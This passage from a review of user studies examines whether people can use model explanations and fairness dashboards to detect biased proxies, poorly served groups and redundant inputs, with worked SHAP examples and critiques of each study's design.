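| Explanations against none, before disclosure | Gender | −0.89 | −0.13 |
| | University | +0.11 (n.s.) | −0.10 |
| After learning of the bias, no explanations | Gender | −0.29 (n.s.) | +0.09 (n.s.) |
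| | University | −0.21 (n.s.) | +0.04 (n.s.) |
| After learning of the bias and the link to gender, no explanations | University | −0.42 | +0.06 (n.s.) |
| After learning of the bias, with explanations | Gender | −0.01 (n.s.) | +0.09 (n.s.) |
| | University | −0.43 | +0.10 |
| After learning of the bias and the link to gender, with explanations | University | −0.66 | +0.16 |

When the chart included gender, people who saw explanations rated the model much less fair than people who did not. Explanations made no significant difference to the rating when the chart included university. Participants could recognise the direct bias just by seeing a bar labelled "gender" and objecting to it. To recognise the indirect bias, they had to know that a particular college was a women's college and realise that the penalty for the college worked as a penalty for being a woman, neither of which the chart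 showed. Even after the general warning about bias, one participant who thought Bryn Mawr was a women's college did not know how to tell from the charts whether the model was discriminating.

People who generally trusted AI were also less likely to notice the indirect bias. For the direct bias, this trust made no significant difference.

### Why people went along with the bias

Explanations lowered parity in both cases, including the one where people had noticed the bias. Participants who saw explanations approved women less often, by 13 percentage points in the gender case and 7 in the university case, while their approval rate for men did not change significantly. Their decisions were still fairer than the model's, but less fair than those of people who saw only its predictions.

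The participants' written reasons suggest how this happened. Without explanations, people used their own opinions of the universities, and one had never heard of Kenyon College. With explanations, they adopted the model's opinion, and one wrote that a female applicant "didn't go to a good college". Goyal and colleagues suggest that the charts helped people rationalise unfair predictions they might otherwise have questioned. Some who saw the gender bar tried to ignore it, but decided the other bars were bad enough to agree with the model anyway. One participant supposed that if the AI was discriminating, it "probably has a good reason to".

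A more charitable reading is that participants could think the model unfair and still consider its prediction the best available answer to the question they were asked. The task was to predict whether an applicant would repay on time, and in the edited records women more often repaid late. Agreeing with the model therefore made people's predictions more accurate, by about 4 percentage points with gender and 2 with university. If the study had asked who *should* get a loan, the gender group might have acted more on what it had noticed.

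The benefits of disclosure are less certain than those in the first comparison. Goyal and colleagues measured them by comparing the same people before and after disclosure, with no group that went without it. Part of the change could therefore come from practice or from the hint that fairness now mattered. The original husky and wolf test had the same weakness. The gains also mostly offset the harm done by explanations. People with explanations and both disclosures had a parity only 0.03 higher than people with neither, which was not a significant difference.

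The study never asked participants to name the proxy, and all of its models were biased. A low fairness rating could therefore have come from someone who had worked out the role of the women's colleges or from someone who distrusted all lending software.

### Newer displays and automated searches

The direction shown in Goyal and colleagues' chart may have been part of the problem. *Bridging Fairness and Explainability* (2025) describes a small test of this kind in which people used highlighted words to audit biased predictions in hate-speech detection. Some highlights showed whether a word pushed towards or away from the prediction, and others showed only how much it mattered. Participants identified bias better without the direction, even when the underlying attributions were the same. One possible reason is that users take the direction as an argument for the prediction, but ask why a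 word matters when they see only a plain highlight.

Another approach is to display the bias itself. *Fairness Explanations Improve Fairness In Human-AI Decision Making* (2026) concerns parole decisions made with advice from COMPAS, a commercial system for predicting reoffending. The explanation showed the model's overall bias and how much each input contributed to it, so users did not have to infer the bias from ordinary attributions. These explanations improved the fairness of decisions, but the researchers had no access to the COMPAS model and produced the explanations with random-number generators. The study is therefore evidence that people respond to a chart of bias, much as they responded to the loan study's disclosures, but not that they learned anything true about COMPAS.

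In other recent work, software does the searching and people judge what it finds. *UNMASK* (2026) describes an automated check for text classifiers. When a word usually appears in texts with a certain label, the software collects the texts that contain the word but have a different correct label. If the model gives these texts the usual label more often than it gives that label to texts without the word, the software selects the word for further testing. Bolaños, Ferrer and Fuentes (2026), in *Uncovering shortcut learning in audio classifiers by discovering recurring concepts*, extract the sounds that drive a classifier's decisions and use language models to describe what they have in common. With this method, they found a model that used laughter to recognise applause.

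Lenders already do something similar with tables. *Now You See Me Now You Don't* (2026) reports that institutions often sort variables into green, yellow and red lists by how closely each one tracks a protected trait, though it is unclear which thresholds suit different demographic groups. Such a list already identifies the suspicious inputs, so the user has to decide whether the suspicion is justified.

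### When the odd-looking input is legitimate

That decision can be hard because some inputs look wrong but are valid. Qu, Arguello and Wang (2024), in *Why is "Problems" Predictive of Positive Sentiment?*, trained models to tell positive from negative product reviews. The models treated "problems" as a sign of a positive review, because satisfied customers write that they had no problems. In reviews of car parts, "fit" was a sign of a negative review, because people mostly mention fit when a part doesn't fit.

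The team gave 300 crowdworkers four such words each. For each word, participants said which kind of review it predicted, listed ways people might use it, and said whether an AI system should treat it as strong evidence. All the words were useful, since removing any of them made the model significantly worse. The 50 people who had no tool got the first question right 50% of the time. They both got it right and accepted the word as evidence only 25% of the time, which is what guessing would produce.

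The other five groups had example reviews, common phrases containing the word, a pie chart of how many reviews with the word were positive, or the pie chart combined with one of the other two. The combinations worked best. People with only the pie chart gave more correct answers, but they knew only that the word predicted positive reviews, not why. They had trouble thinking of realistic uses for the word and did not find the tool significantly more understandable or trustworthy than having none.

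A detection task that rewards users for flagging whatever looks strange would penalise someone who correctly accepted "problems". People's explanations for strange inputs aren't reliable either. Qu and colleagues cite an experiment by Schuff and colleagues in which researchers highlighted words at random, and participants invented reasons why those words were predictive.

But the correct answer in this study was always to accept the word, so a tool that made people accept everything would have scored well, and the pie chart might be such a tool. A similar chart for the invented lender would correctly show that most borrowers in Hillside repay, which could persuade a loan officer that the postcode is sound evidence. A fairer test would mix words like "problems" with planted faults that predict the outcome just as well, and measure whether the tool helps people tell them apart.

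## Asking users to find groups the model serves poorly

A loan officer looking for a proxy can check the model's inputs one by one, but an officer looking for groups the model serves poorly has no such list to work through. The officer has to choose how to divide the applicants and which outcome or type of error to compare, then make the comparison and name the group with the worst result. An interface can do some or all of this, but the more it does, the less researchers can infer from a correct answer about what the user understood.

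A poor choice at either of the first two steps can obscure the fault. For example, comparing approval rates hides the invented lender's wrongful refusals of young applicants. An officer who compares wrongful refusals but divides the applicants at 40 instead of 25 sees a smaller gap than the true one, which is 27% against 12%. If half of the older applicants who would have repaid are under 40, the rates become 22.5% and 12%. The officer would then report that the model fails people under 40, although it treats those between 25 and 40 no worse than those over 40.

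### Four measures of unequal treatment

Verheyden and colleagues built a dashboard called FairAware to help people without technical training compare groups. It displays the results of an algorithm that suggests job vacancies to candidates. The algorithm compares each candidate's skills with those the vacancy requires, then either suggests the vacancy or doesn't. FairAware describes how each group fares with four measures:

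- *Group balance* is the group's suggestion rate minus the average rate. Zero means parity. The formal name is statistical parity, which is another term for demographic parity.
- *Impact ratio* is the group's suggestion rate divided by the rate for the most privileged group. A value below 0.8 fails the four-fifths rule.
- *Consistency* is the share of a candidate's closest matches in the data who got the same recommendation, averaged over the group.
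- *What-if fairness* is the share of candidates whose recommendation would change if a trait such as their gender were different.

Suppose the algorithm considers 600 men and 400 women for a vacancy, and suggests it to 300 of the men (50%) and 140 of the women (35%), or 44% of all candidates. The second column below keeps the rates for men and women but changes the proportions of men and women among the candidates.

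| | 600 men, 400 women | 100 men, 900 women |
|---|---|---|
| Suggestion rate for men | 50% | 50% |
| Suggestion rate for women | 35% | 35% |
| Average rate | 44% | 36.5% |
| Group balance for women | −9 points | −1.5 points |
| Impact ratio for women | 0.70 | 0.70 |

When most candidates are women, they pull the average down towards their own rate, so their group balance looks almost fair. The impact ratio doesn't change, because it compares women with men directly. But it is easy to mistake a high impact ratio for a sign of unfairness. Verheyden and colleagues do so in one sentence of their discussion, although by their definition a ratio near 1 means that the group does about as well as the most privileged one.

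Consistency and what-if fairness concern individuals, and both can miss a disadvantage that a whole group shares. If the algorithm suggested the vacancy to no women, and each woman's closest matches were other women, consistency for women would be perfect. What-if fairness can miss proxies. Verheyden and colleagues planted a disadvantage for women by giving them two fewer skills on average. Changing the gender in a woman's record but not her skills would not change how well she matched a vacancy.

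None of the four measures depends on whether a recommendation was right, so none can directly reveal that a model makes more errors for one group. For the lender's faulty model, group balance would be zero and the impact ratio 1. Another measure, equal opportunity, would reveal the problem because it compares approval rates only among people who would repay. Those rates are 73% for applicants under 25 and 88% for the rest. In *Measuring Non-Expert Comprehension of Machine Learning Fairness Metrics*, Saha, Schumann and colleagues (2020) developed a test of whether lay people understand equal opportunity and two other measures, including demographic parity. They tested understanding of the definitions, while Verheyden and colleagues wanted to know whether people could use such measures in a working tool.

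FairAware also combines its four measures into an overall fairness score. It converts each measure to a common scale on which higher is better, then adds them using weights the user can change. Its home page displays the three groups with the worst overall scores. Below them, users can pick an attribute such as age and see the overall score and all four measures for each age group.

### The FairAware study

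Verheyden and colleagues recruited 35 HR employees and 35 job seekers through Prolific. The HR employees had to answer at least three of five questions about their field correctly to take part. After a tutorial of about nine minutes, everyone took a test on the measures and the overall score. They then spent about 17 minutes on three tasks:

1. Choose the attribute you find most important, and name the group within it that experiences the most bias.
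2. Set the weights of the four measures to match your own idea of fairness.
3. Find another attribute that might have contributed to the bias from the first task.

Afterwards they repeated the test and rated both their own understanding and how demanding the work had been.

In the first task, 42 of the 70 participants named the right group. Another 14 gave unclear answers, typically naming an attribute ("gender") instead of a group ("female"). A more lenient marker might have accepted some of these. The remaining 14 were wrong, but only four named the wrong group. Of the other ten, eight were too vague in some other way, one named a fairness measure, and one didn't know. HR employees and job seekers did about equally well.

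The understanding test had nine questions, six of them open-ended. One question was what would happen to the overall score if a group's balance went from 1.3% to −20%. The median test score was 39.6% before the tasks and 43.2% afterwards. The improvement was statistically significant for the whole sample and for job seekers, but not for HR employees. Everyone answered the same questions twice, and no group retook the test without using the dashboard in between, so practice alone could explain a gain this small.

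In the first round, 40 participants chose the correct meaning of "impact ratio" from a list. When the next question asked them to explain the term in their own words, with the list still in view, 16 of the 40 scored zero. If the test had been entirely multiple-choice, the participants would have seemed to understand more than they did.

Neither the test scores nor the self-ratings predicted who would name the right group. Verheyden and colleagues report that time on task was the only significant predictor (p = 0.011), and conclude that people need more time with such a tool than one short session allows. But participants chose how long to spend, so those who took longer may have been more careful people who would also have done better in a short session. The successful participants were also significantly younger, which is hard to reconcile with the claim that time was the only significant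 predictor.

### The gap between felt and tested understanding

Participants' ratings of their own understanding correlated only weakly with their scores on the second test (0.262, where 0 means no relationship and 1 a perfect one). The ratings correlated more strongly with how familiar participants had felt with fairness measures beforehand (0.51), and those who found the work demanding tended to rate their understanding lower (−0.43). Verheyden and colleagues conclude that the ratings reflected confidence rather than comprehension, and warn that people most familiar with fairness measures may be most at risk of overconfidence.

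The wording may explain part of the gap. The test was about how the measures and the overall score work, but the ratings were mostly about using the system. One of the four statements began "Even though I don't understand exactly how the system works" and then said that the person knew how to get insights from it. Someone who could find the worst-treated group but not explain the score would be right to agree, which would raise their rated understanding.

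Even so, if the ratings had measured people's ability to use the dashboard, those with high ratings should have done better at the first task, and they didn't. The same mismatch appeared with a page that showed how the attributes were related, which the team had built for questions like the third task. Seven people called it the most helpful part of the dashboard, but only two of them used it for that task.

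### What a correct answer could mean

Verheyden and colleagues report that most people spotted a bias, "but not because of understanding it", and explain that the tool shows the worst groups "at a glance". That explanation also weakens the claim that people spotted a bias, because a correct answer may show only that they read the screen. Someone who chose gender could look up the gender groups on the home page and write down the one with the lowest score, and the researchers marked answers against that same score.

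Some participants may have identified the planted disparities from general knowledge. The disparities imitated common biases that HR employees had described in interviews, and affected women, people aged 54 and over, and people who did not speak the local language. Someone could have chosen gender and written "women", or chosen age and written "older people", because they already knew of those biases. Without a control group, or a second version of the algorithm that treated a different group worst, the team couldn't tell how many participants had done so.

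The study also didn't compare the dashboard with another interface, so we can't judge whether 42 out of 70 is good. A plain table of suggestion rates might have done as well. The result could even count against the dashboard, since 28 people failed to give a clear, correct answer although the answer was on the screen. The first task's instructions may be part of the reason, because they asked for both an attribute and a group, and people new to the subject easily confuse the two.

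*FairSight* (2019) describes a tool for ranking loan applicants fairly, which its developers tested against Google's What-If Tool. Twenty people, mostly graduate students, used both. On the nine questions that both tools could answer, they were right 95% of the time with FairSight and 80% with the What-If Tool. An answer counted as correct if the person pointed to the relevant information on the screen, such as a fairness score of 0.85. The comparison therefore shows that FairSight made information easier to find, but not whether people understood it.

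*GLEaN* (2026), a more recent comparison, concerns bias in a program that generates pictures from text. The researchers generated many portraits for each description, such as "a nurse" or "a felon", and blended them into one typical face. They showed 291 people in the United States either these blended faces or a table of data. Both groups reported similarly substantial gender and skin-tone bias, but the people with the portraits spent about a third less time looking (56 seconds against 83). A better display might therefore have saved successful FairAware users some of the extra time they spent. As in the FairAware study, participants may have reported biases they already expected to find.

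### When the screen doesn't name the group

The task is much harder if users have to work out for themselves what the badly served cases have in common. Johnson, Cabrera and colleagues tested this in *Where Does My Model Underperform?* (2023), using a model that detects objects in photographs. The photos had no labels for groups such as "snowy scenes" or "broccoli on pizza". Two programs, Domino and PlaneSpot, searched for clusters of similar photos in which the model often missed the object. The 15 participants, all computer science students, looked at 20 photos from each cluster and described a group on which the model did badly. For comparison, they did the same with random collections of the model's mistakes.

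The researchers had planted no faults, so they had no list of right answers. They checked a description by finding new photos that matched it and running the model on them. They counted the description as correct if the model's accuracy on those photos was at least 20 percentage points lower than its accuracy on the object in general. They found enough matching photos to check 136 of the 180 descriptions.

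| Photos shown | Correct descriptions |
|---|---|
| Random mistakes | 35% |
| PlaneSpot clusters | 49% |
| Domino clusters | 73% |

Only Domino did significantly better than the random mistakes. Participants found the clusters from both programs easier to describe than the random mistakes, so PlaneSpot would have looked as successful as Domino by that measure. A description that fitted most of the photos in a cluster was no more likely to be correct than one that fitted few. Johnson and colleagues suggest that this happens because the programs look for mistakes. A cluster might contain 15 snowy photos that the model got wrong and leave out hundreds that it got right. A user who accurately describes that cluster as snowy photos could wrongly conclude that the model fails in snow.

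Users also disagreed about what they were seeing. Three people saw each cluster that the two programs produced, and all three described the same group for only a quarter of the clusters. FairAware avoids this problem by using groups that already have names, but it can't find a group that nobody has thought to record.

Most users are unlikely to infer that a system serves a group poorly if the interface shows only the make-up of the training data. Penn State's *Most users cannot identify AI bias, even in training data* describes three experiments in which 769 people judged whether an emotion-recognition system treated racial groups equally. In some versions, nearly all the happy faces in the training data were white and nearly all the sad ones Black. Most participants noticed no bias in the training data, and began to notice it mainly when they saw the system misclassify Black people's expressions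 while getting white people's right. Black participants were more likely to see a problem, especially when the training data overrepresented Black people among the sad faces.

### Accurate information that hides the group

An interface can also make an underserved group harder to notice without displaying anything false. Correll, Havens and Nourani (2026) tested this in *"Trust Junk" Leads to Unjustified Support for Highly Discriminatory Predictive Models*, using an extreme model that predicted that Black men would fail the US bar exam, which people must pass to practise law, and that everyone else would pass. They take the term "trust junk" from earlier work and use it for material that makes an explanation more persuasive without helping anyone judge the model.

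Each participant saw eight candidates with the model's predictions and judged whether each candidate would pass. The researchers then asked about trust and fairness, and had participants describe the model in their own words. There were three conditions:

| Condition | What participants saw | People | Average trust score | Rated fairness across race (1 to 7) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Baseline | Who built the model, the candidate's profile and the prediction | 28 | 16.8 | 3.9 |
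| Model | The same, with accuracy figures | 27 | 20.1 | 4.8 |
| Everything | The same again, with charts of the candidate's scores and three similar past candidates | 28 | 25.3 | 4.8 |

In the baseline condition, 12 of the 28 participants mentioned a problem with race or gender, and a smaller proportion did in each of the other two conditions. Nobody fully worked out the model's rule, but one person in each condition got part of it, with answers such as "race" and "family income".

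Adding accuracy figures went with a higher rating for racial fairness, but did not by itself significantly increase trust in the model or agreement with it. Both rose when participants saw everything; they then agreed with 82.6% of the model's predictions, compared with 69.5% in the other two conditions. Ratings of gender fairness, overall bias and ethics did not differ significantly between conditions. However, with fewer than 30 people in each condition, the study could easily have missed a moderate effect.

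The model correctly predicted the results of 93.7% of candidates, but predicting that everyone would pass would have been correct for 94.8%. The two methods differ only in their predictions for Black men, so more than half of the Black men the model predicted would fail must have passed. Participants couldn't work this out from the accuracy figure because the interface didn't show the overall pass rate.

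The panel of similar candidates also hid the rule, because it showed how those people had actually done in the exam but not what the model would have predicted for them. A participant might see a Black man who had passed and not learn that the model would have failed him.

Correll and colleagues made these omissions deliberately, and no condition included the information that would have exposed the fault. A two-line table of predicted failures, with 100% for Black men and 0% for everyone else, would have made the rule obvious. The experiment is therefore good evidence that people can mistake more information for a better model, but it doesn't show whether the extra charts would still mislead people who also had that table.

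### Ranking two models by bias

An organisation choosing between two systems may only need to know which is less biased. Nguyen, Michels and colleagues (2024) studied this question for text classifiers in *NOMATTERXAI*. Their method replaces words that should not matter, such as "he" with "she", and checks whether the model's decision stays the same. For the user study, they swapped the gender words in 500 examples and summarised each model's result in one sentence giving the percentage of decisions that stayed the same.

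Nguyen and colleagues recruited 149 people through Amazon Mechanical Turk, a marketplace for small online tasks, and kept the answers of 120. Each person read the sentences for two models and chose the one they thought was less biased towards gender. The three models had bias scores of 17.1%, 5.5% and 0.7%, and people did significantly better than guessing for every pair. Nguyen and colleagues conclude that their explanations help users compare models, but they report only the statistical tests, not how many people answered correctly.

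The question required even less than FairAware's first task. The instructions defined an unbiased system as one whose decisions don't change when the gender does, so the answer was whichever sentence had the higher percentage. The statistical evidence was strongest for the two models closest in bias and weakest for the two furthest apart. That would be odd if people were judging how biased the models were, but less odd if they were comparing two numbers.

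The participants who remained may also have been better at this task than most people. The researchers excluded anyone who failed an attention check, which asked whether a system is biased if it treats "this man is ugly" and "this woman is ugly" alike. This question tests whether people understand the definition of bias, so the main result excludes those who misunderstood it. Nguyen and colleagues found that people who passed the check also ranked more accurately.

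The method does more to find the poorly served groups than the users do. Someone has to suspect gender, choose the words to swap and run the model again, and by then the ranking is known. The study gives useful evidence that the sentence is readable, which matters if a company has to tell its customers how a product performed. It offers little guidance for an organisation that wants its own staff to discover which groups a model treats badly.

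### Judging fairness from four kinds of explanation

Earlier research asked people whether a decision was fair without asking them to name a group. Dodge, Liao and colleagues (2019), in *Explaining Models*, trained a model to predict reoffending from the COMPAS data, with race as one of its inputs. They made a second version with data they had processed to remove most of the effect of race. The 160 participants, also from Mechanical Turk, each saw six defendants, with predictions from one version and one of four styles of explanation:

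- *Influence* used plus and minus signs to show how strongly each trait counted in the model.
- *Demographic* gave the share of past defendants with each trait who had reoffended.
- *Sensitivity* listed the changes to this defendant that would reverse the prediction, such as being white.
- *Case* gave the outcomes of identical or similar past defendants.

The researchers chose two of the six defendants because changing only their race would have reversed the original model's prediction. Participants rated from 1 to 7 how much they agreed that the software had made each prediction fairly.

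On average, people rated the original model as less fair than the processed, less biased one, and rated predictions that depended on race as less fair than the others. General distrust of software can't explain these ratings, because the study included the less biased model for comparison. The sensitivity and case explanations, which concern one defendant at a time, tended to make the difference between defendants clearer than the other two explanations did. The evidence for this was fairly weak until the researchers accounted for participants' existing opinions.

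Participants' fairness ratings depended heavily on those opinions. The sensitivity explanation stated outright that a defendant would have received a different prediction if he had been white, but it lowered ratings only among people who already thought using race was unfair. The roughly one third of participants who thought using race was fair or had no strong view did not rate the original model as less fair than the processed one, whichever explanation they saw.

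A person who overlooks the role of race and a person who sees it and approves can therefore give the same high rating. Researchers could tell them apart by first asking which group the model treats worse, a question with a checkable answer, and then asking whether that treatment is fair.

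## Asking users to find inputs that could be dropped

People can reasonably interpret the question "Which inputs does this model not need?" in three ways. An input may have no effect on the model's predictions, another input may carry the same information, or the organisation may have no good reason to use the input, however much it improves the predictions. Researchers who don't specify which meaning they intend may mark a sensible answer wrong.

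| What is true of the input | Question for the user | How researchers check the answer |
|---|---|---|
| The model ignores it (irrelevant) | Which input could take any value without changing the output? | Change its value and run the model again |
| Other inputs carry the same information (redundant) | Which input could you remove, if you retrained the model, without making it less accurate? | Retrain without it and compare the errors on new cases |
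| The model should not use it | Which input should the model not rely on? | Judge what the input means |

An input can pass one check and fail another. In the invented lender's faulty model, years of schooling is relevant but redundant, while postcode improves the predictions but shouldn't be in the model.

Ribeiro and colleagues scored people's answers about what a model should not use, and didn't need experts to judge every input. They took the text classifier that had learned giveaways such as author names, and asked crowdworkers which words to delete. In each round, a participant saw ten texts, with up to ten important words for each. The researchers then retrained the classifier without the deleted words and tested it on web pages the participants didn't know about, where its accuracy improved. In the usual accuracy check, deleting the giveaways would probably have looked like a mistake,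 because they helped the classifier there. But people deleted 157 to 200 words on average, depending on how the software chose the texts, so the improvement shows only that their deletions were right on balance.

### How copies share the credit

Feature attributions are a poor guide to redundancy because inputs that carry the same information share the credit for it. Suppose a model has three inputs, of which x1 and x2 are identical copies and x3 is separate. In one case all three equal 1, against a baseline of 0, and the model is

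2·x1 + 2·x2 + 3·x3

The output is 7, of which SHAP assigns 2 to each copy and 3 to x3, so x3 ranks first even though the copied information contributes 4. A user who dropped the two lowest-ranked inputs would remove both copies, and with them the most useful information in the model.

| What the researchers do | Model | Output | Credit to x1 | Credit to x2 | Credit to x3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
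| Nothing | 2·x1 + 2·x2 + 3·x3 | 7 | 2 | 2 | 3 |
| Set x1 to 0 without retraining | 2·x1 + 2·x2 + 3·x3 | 5 | 0 | 2 | 3 |
| Remove x1 and retrain | 4·x2 + 3·x3 | 7 | – | 4 | 3 |
| Remove both copies and retrain | 3·x3 | 3 | – | – | 3 |

Removing x1 without retraining the model lowers the output by 2, which makes x1 look necessary. But x1 and x2 are always equal in real data, so removing only x1 tests the model on a case that can't occur, like an applicant with a doctorate and four years of schooling. Retraining the model without x1 doubles the weight on x2, returns the output to 7, and moves x2 to the top of the ranking.

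The two copies needn't have equal weights, because any two weights that add up to 4 give the same predictions on real cases. If training produces weights of 4 and 0, x2 has no effect on the predictions, so it is both irrelevant and redundant. With weights of 10 and −6, SHAP would show two identical inputs pushing the prediction in opposite directions. *Enhancing ML Models Interpretability for Credit Scoring* (2025) warns that this can happen with highly correlated inputs, and recommends checking correlations before choosing which inputs to keep. Its procedure starts with the 25 highest-ranked inputs and removes the lower-ranked one of each highly correlated pair, unless that input is in the top ten. The exception has some support, since removing a top-ten input often made the model worse, but two copies would both be kept if they both ranked in the top ten.

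Some versions of SHAP give credit to a copy of an input even when the model ignores that copy. Suppose x1 and x2 are always equal and the model gives them weights of 4 and 0. If the calculation reveals x2 first, the expected output rises by 4, because knowing x2 also means knowing x1. Revealing x1 first has the same effect, so averaging over the two orders gives each copy 2. A version that changes the inputs independently would give them 4 and 0. Users would therefore need to know which version produced the explanation to tell whether the model ignores an input.

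Credit also moves in models trained on real data. *Why Is SHAP Not a Reliable Standalone Explanation Framework for Malware Detection?* (2026) describes giving a malware detector a redundant partner for each of 20 inputs. The detector's accuracy did not change, but the SHAP credit for the original inputs fell by about half, from 4.08 to 2.06. In a detector built with a different algorithm, some groups of inputs lost more than 80% of their credit, while a few briefly gained some.

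Adding the shares back together sometimes undoes the split. It works in the example above, where 2 and 2 make 4. *AquaSense-ICS* (2026), which presents a water quality dataset, adds the shares for columns that each have five altered copies, on the grounds that tree-based models divide importance among copies arbitrarily. But in *Towards Ground Truth Explainability on Tabular Data* (2020), the summed SHAP values for a neural network did not match those from the same data without redundant inputs. That experiment also added two nuisance inputs and trained a new network, so redundancy may not explain the whole difference.

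Another remedy is to compute importance differently. *Ultra-marginal Feature Importance* (2022) proposes a measure that should not lower an input's score when someone adds a near-copy of it, and it came close to this in a simulation. This would stop x3 from overtaking the copied information in the ranking, but a user still couldn't tell from the scores alone which inputs overlap.

### What retraining can and cannot settle

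*Feature Importance* (2023) discusses a measure called LOCO, which is the accuracy a model loses when someone retrains it without one input. For a weighted sum, it comes to

LOCO = (the input's weight)² × (average squared error when predicting the input from the other inputs)

Since x2 predicts x1 perfectly, the second factor is zero and x1 scores 0, whatever its weight. x2 also scores 0 for the same reason, so a user who saw only these LOCO scores might drop both. SHAP, by contrast, can make each copy look necessary. Researchers have to retrain the model without either input to find out whether both can be dropped.

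Inputs don't have to be copies to be redundant. *MinShap* (2026) gives the example of a chain in which each input equals the one before it plus random noise, and the outcome equals the last input plus noise:

x1 → x2 → x3 → outcome

Once x3 is known, x1 and x2 add no information about the outcome, so a retrained model could do without both. Shapley values, on which SHAP is based, still give them credit. Here they measure how much of the variation in the outcome each input explains, averaged over every order in which the inputs could be added. x1 gets credit because it explains some of the variation when it is added first. If x1 and each noise term have a variance of 1, the average credit is 0.33 for x1, 0.83 for x2 and 1.83 for x3. All three inputs would look useful to a user, even though a retrained model would need only x3.

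Dropping an input can have very little effect on a model's accuracy. In *Beyond Detection Accuracy* (2026), which concerns software for detecting network intrusions, retraining a model on five million records without an input called Number lowered its F1 score, a common measure of accuracy, from 0.985597 to 0.985574. In a simpler model, the false-positive rate fell from 0.97% to 0.82%. The paper concludes that a high importance score doesn't show that a model needs an input. An answer key for redundancy therefore needs a limit, set in advance, on how much accuracy a model may lose before an input counts as necessary.

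### Eleven data scientists and a duplicated column

The most direct test of whether people notice redundant inputs is in *Interpreting Interpretability* (Kaur, Nori and colleagues, 2020). The researchers first interviewed six data scientists at a large technology company about problems in their daily work, then built those problems into an exercise for eleven others. The exercise used 1994 US census records and a model that predicted whether a person earned more than $50,000.

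Each participant received the data, the model, a printed tutorial and a randomly chosen explanation tool. Five used SHAP, and six used a generalised additive model (GAM), which adds up a separate contribution from each input, so users can look directly at the curve for age or education. After exploring on their own, participants answered ten questions, six of which were about the problems below.

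| Problem | What the researchers did | Who noticed |
|---|---|---|
| Missing values | Replaced age with the average, 38, for 10% of the people earning over $50,000 | 4 of 11 |
| Duplicate categories | Gave federal employees three different labels | 1 of 11 |
| Redundant inputs | Included Education and EducationNum, which hold the same information | 3 of 11 |
| Arbitrary categories | Sorted weekly working hours into four bands | 3 of 11 |
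| Outdated data | Asked whether the model would work on current data | 10 of 11 |
| Too little evidence | Asked how to improve the model, based on 20 of its mistakes | 8 of 11 |

Kaur and colleagues report that participants noticed 2.5 problems on average, although the counts in the table work out at 2.6. Both figures overstate how much the tools helped, because the two problems that most participants noticed were not faults in the data, and a data scientist could recognise both from experience, without a chart. Across the group, participants noticed the four faults in the data 11 times out of a possible 44.

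The marking was also generous, because participants got credit if their answer to the relevant question showed any confusion or suspicion, or called for more testing. Some of the three people credited with spotting the redundant columns may have found them odd without realising that one could be dropped. But the researchers asked how each column related to income, not whether the model needed both. A participant could have answered correctly by describing the two charts, and might have spotted the overlap if asked about it. So the 3 of 11 result is better evidence of what people notice unprompted than of what they can work out.

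Participants were nevertheless confident, rating their understanding of the charts at 5.6 on average, on a scale from 1 to 7, and their confidence that the explanations were reasonable at 5.0. Their average trust in the tools rose only slightly, from 3.70 before using them to 3.90 afterwards. Several took the charts at face value. One wrote of the spike at age 38, which the researchers had created, "Not sure why, but the explanation clearly shows it... makes sense." Others trusted the tools because they were publicly available and widely used.

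The study had no group without explanations and no version of the data without the faults. It therefore can't show whether SHAP or the GAM helped anyone find the redundant columns, or how often people would have suspected two columns that did not overlap.

### Charts with the wrong names

Kaur and colleagues followed this with a survey of 197 people who had experience of machine learning. The data, models and tools were the same, but participants saw prepared charts and couldn't explore the data themselves. For about half of the participants, the researchers had rearranged the input names on the charts so that the least important inputs appeared most important and vice versa. Anyone who used these charts to decide what to drop would have dropped the most important inputs.

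Participants who saw the rearranged charts were less confident that the model was reasonable, which suggests that many sensed something was wrong. But the rearrangement made no significant difference to how reasonable they found the explanations, how ready they thought the model was for deployment, or how often they voiced suspicion about the data, model or tool, which few people did. Across the whole survey, about two-thirds rated the model as ready to deploy, 14.2% were neutral and 18.3% gave low ratings. One participant with a rearranged SHAP chart went through the traits it linked to high income, including being married and being white, and decided that this "makes actual sense".

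The rearrangement also had no significant effect on accuracy in the four multiple-choice questions. These asked, for example, which input was the third most important according to the explanation, so users who read a false chart correctly got full marks.

GAM users answered these questions more accurately than SHAP users and found the work less demanding. When the names were rearranged, GAM users were also more sceptical of the model. The two tools explained different models, because the SHAP software could not handle the GAM, but the models were about equally accurate (0.907 and 0.904).

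Only 5.6% of people accurately described the score axis on the chart for a single prediction, and 1.9% did so for each of the other two kinds of chart. About half did not understand the axis at all, and many of them thought it showed the model's predictions or the true outcomes. Someone who doesn't know that the scores are shares of a total has no reason to suspect that two inputs might be splitting one share between them. People who felt they understood the charts did tend to read them more accurately, though (a correlation of 0.49). Those with more experience of machine learning also gave lower deployment ratings.

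### Showing people what makes no difference

Irrelevant inputs have received more attention than redundant ones, partly because researchers can check for irrelevance without retraining anything. In the forbidden-features task in *A Sim2Real Approach for Identifying Task-Relevant Properties in Interpretable Machine Learning*, users judge whether a named input affected a single decision. Explanations that described the model faithfully helped people most, which makes sense because an explanation that leaves out an input with a small effect would lead to the wrong answer.

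Most explanations emphasise what matters and leave users to infer what doesn't. Mertes, Karle and colleagues (2022), in *Alterfactual Explanations*, tried the reverse. An alterfactual explanation changes the irrelevant inputs as much as possible, while leaving the model's output and its closeness to a different decision unchanged. They tested the idea on an imaginary AI for detecting forged documents, which followed these rules:

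- A document with 50 words or fewer is forged.
- A document with 51 to 150 words is forged if the parchment is light or medium.
- Every other document is authentic.

The year of creation never matters, and the colour of the parchment matters only for documents of a certain length. For a forged document with 40 words on dark parchment from 150 BC, the alterfactual showed 40 words on light parchment from 200 AD. The counterfactual changed only the word count, to 51, which would make the document authentic.

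The 113 participants, recruited through Amazon Mechanical Turk, saw alterfactuals, counterfactuals, both or neither. They predicted the AI's decisions on eight documents, then rated how relevant each input was. The groups did not differ significantly in their predictions. The alterfactual group judged relevance better than every other group, including the one that saw both kinds of explanation. Two explanations at once may have been too much for that group to take in.

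With alterfactuals, people did better on the parchment, but the groups did not differ significantly on the year of creation, the only input that was always irrelevant. This makes the result weaker evidence than it appears that alterfactuals help people recognise irrelevant inputs. People seem to have learned that an input can matter in some cases and not in others.

Even that result is uncertain. Participants in the explanation groups could choose whether to open the explanations, and the researchers moved those who never did into the group without explanations. The satisfaction questionnaire covered only the three explanation groups, and its statistics imply that 45 people remained in them. Random assignment to four equal groups would have put about 85 people in those three. The group without explanations therefore contained many people who had made less effort, and the explanation groups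 were small.

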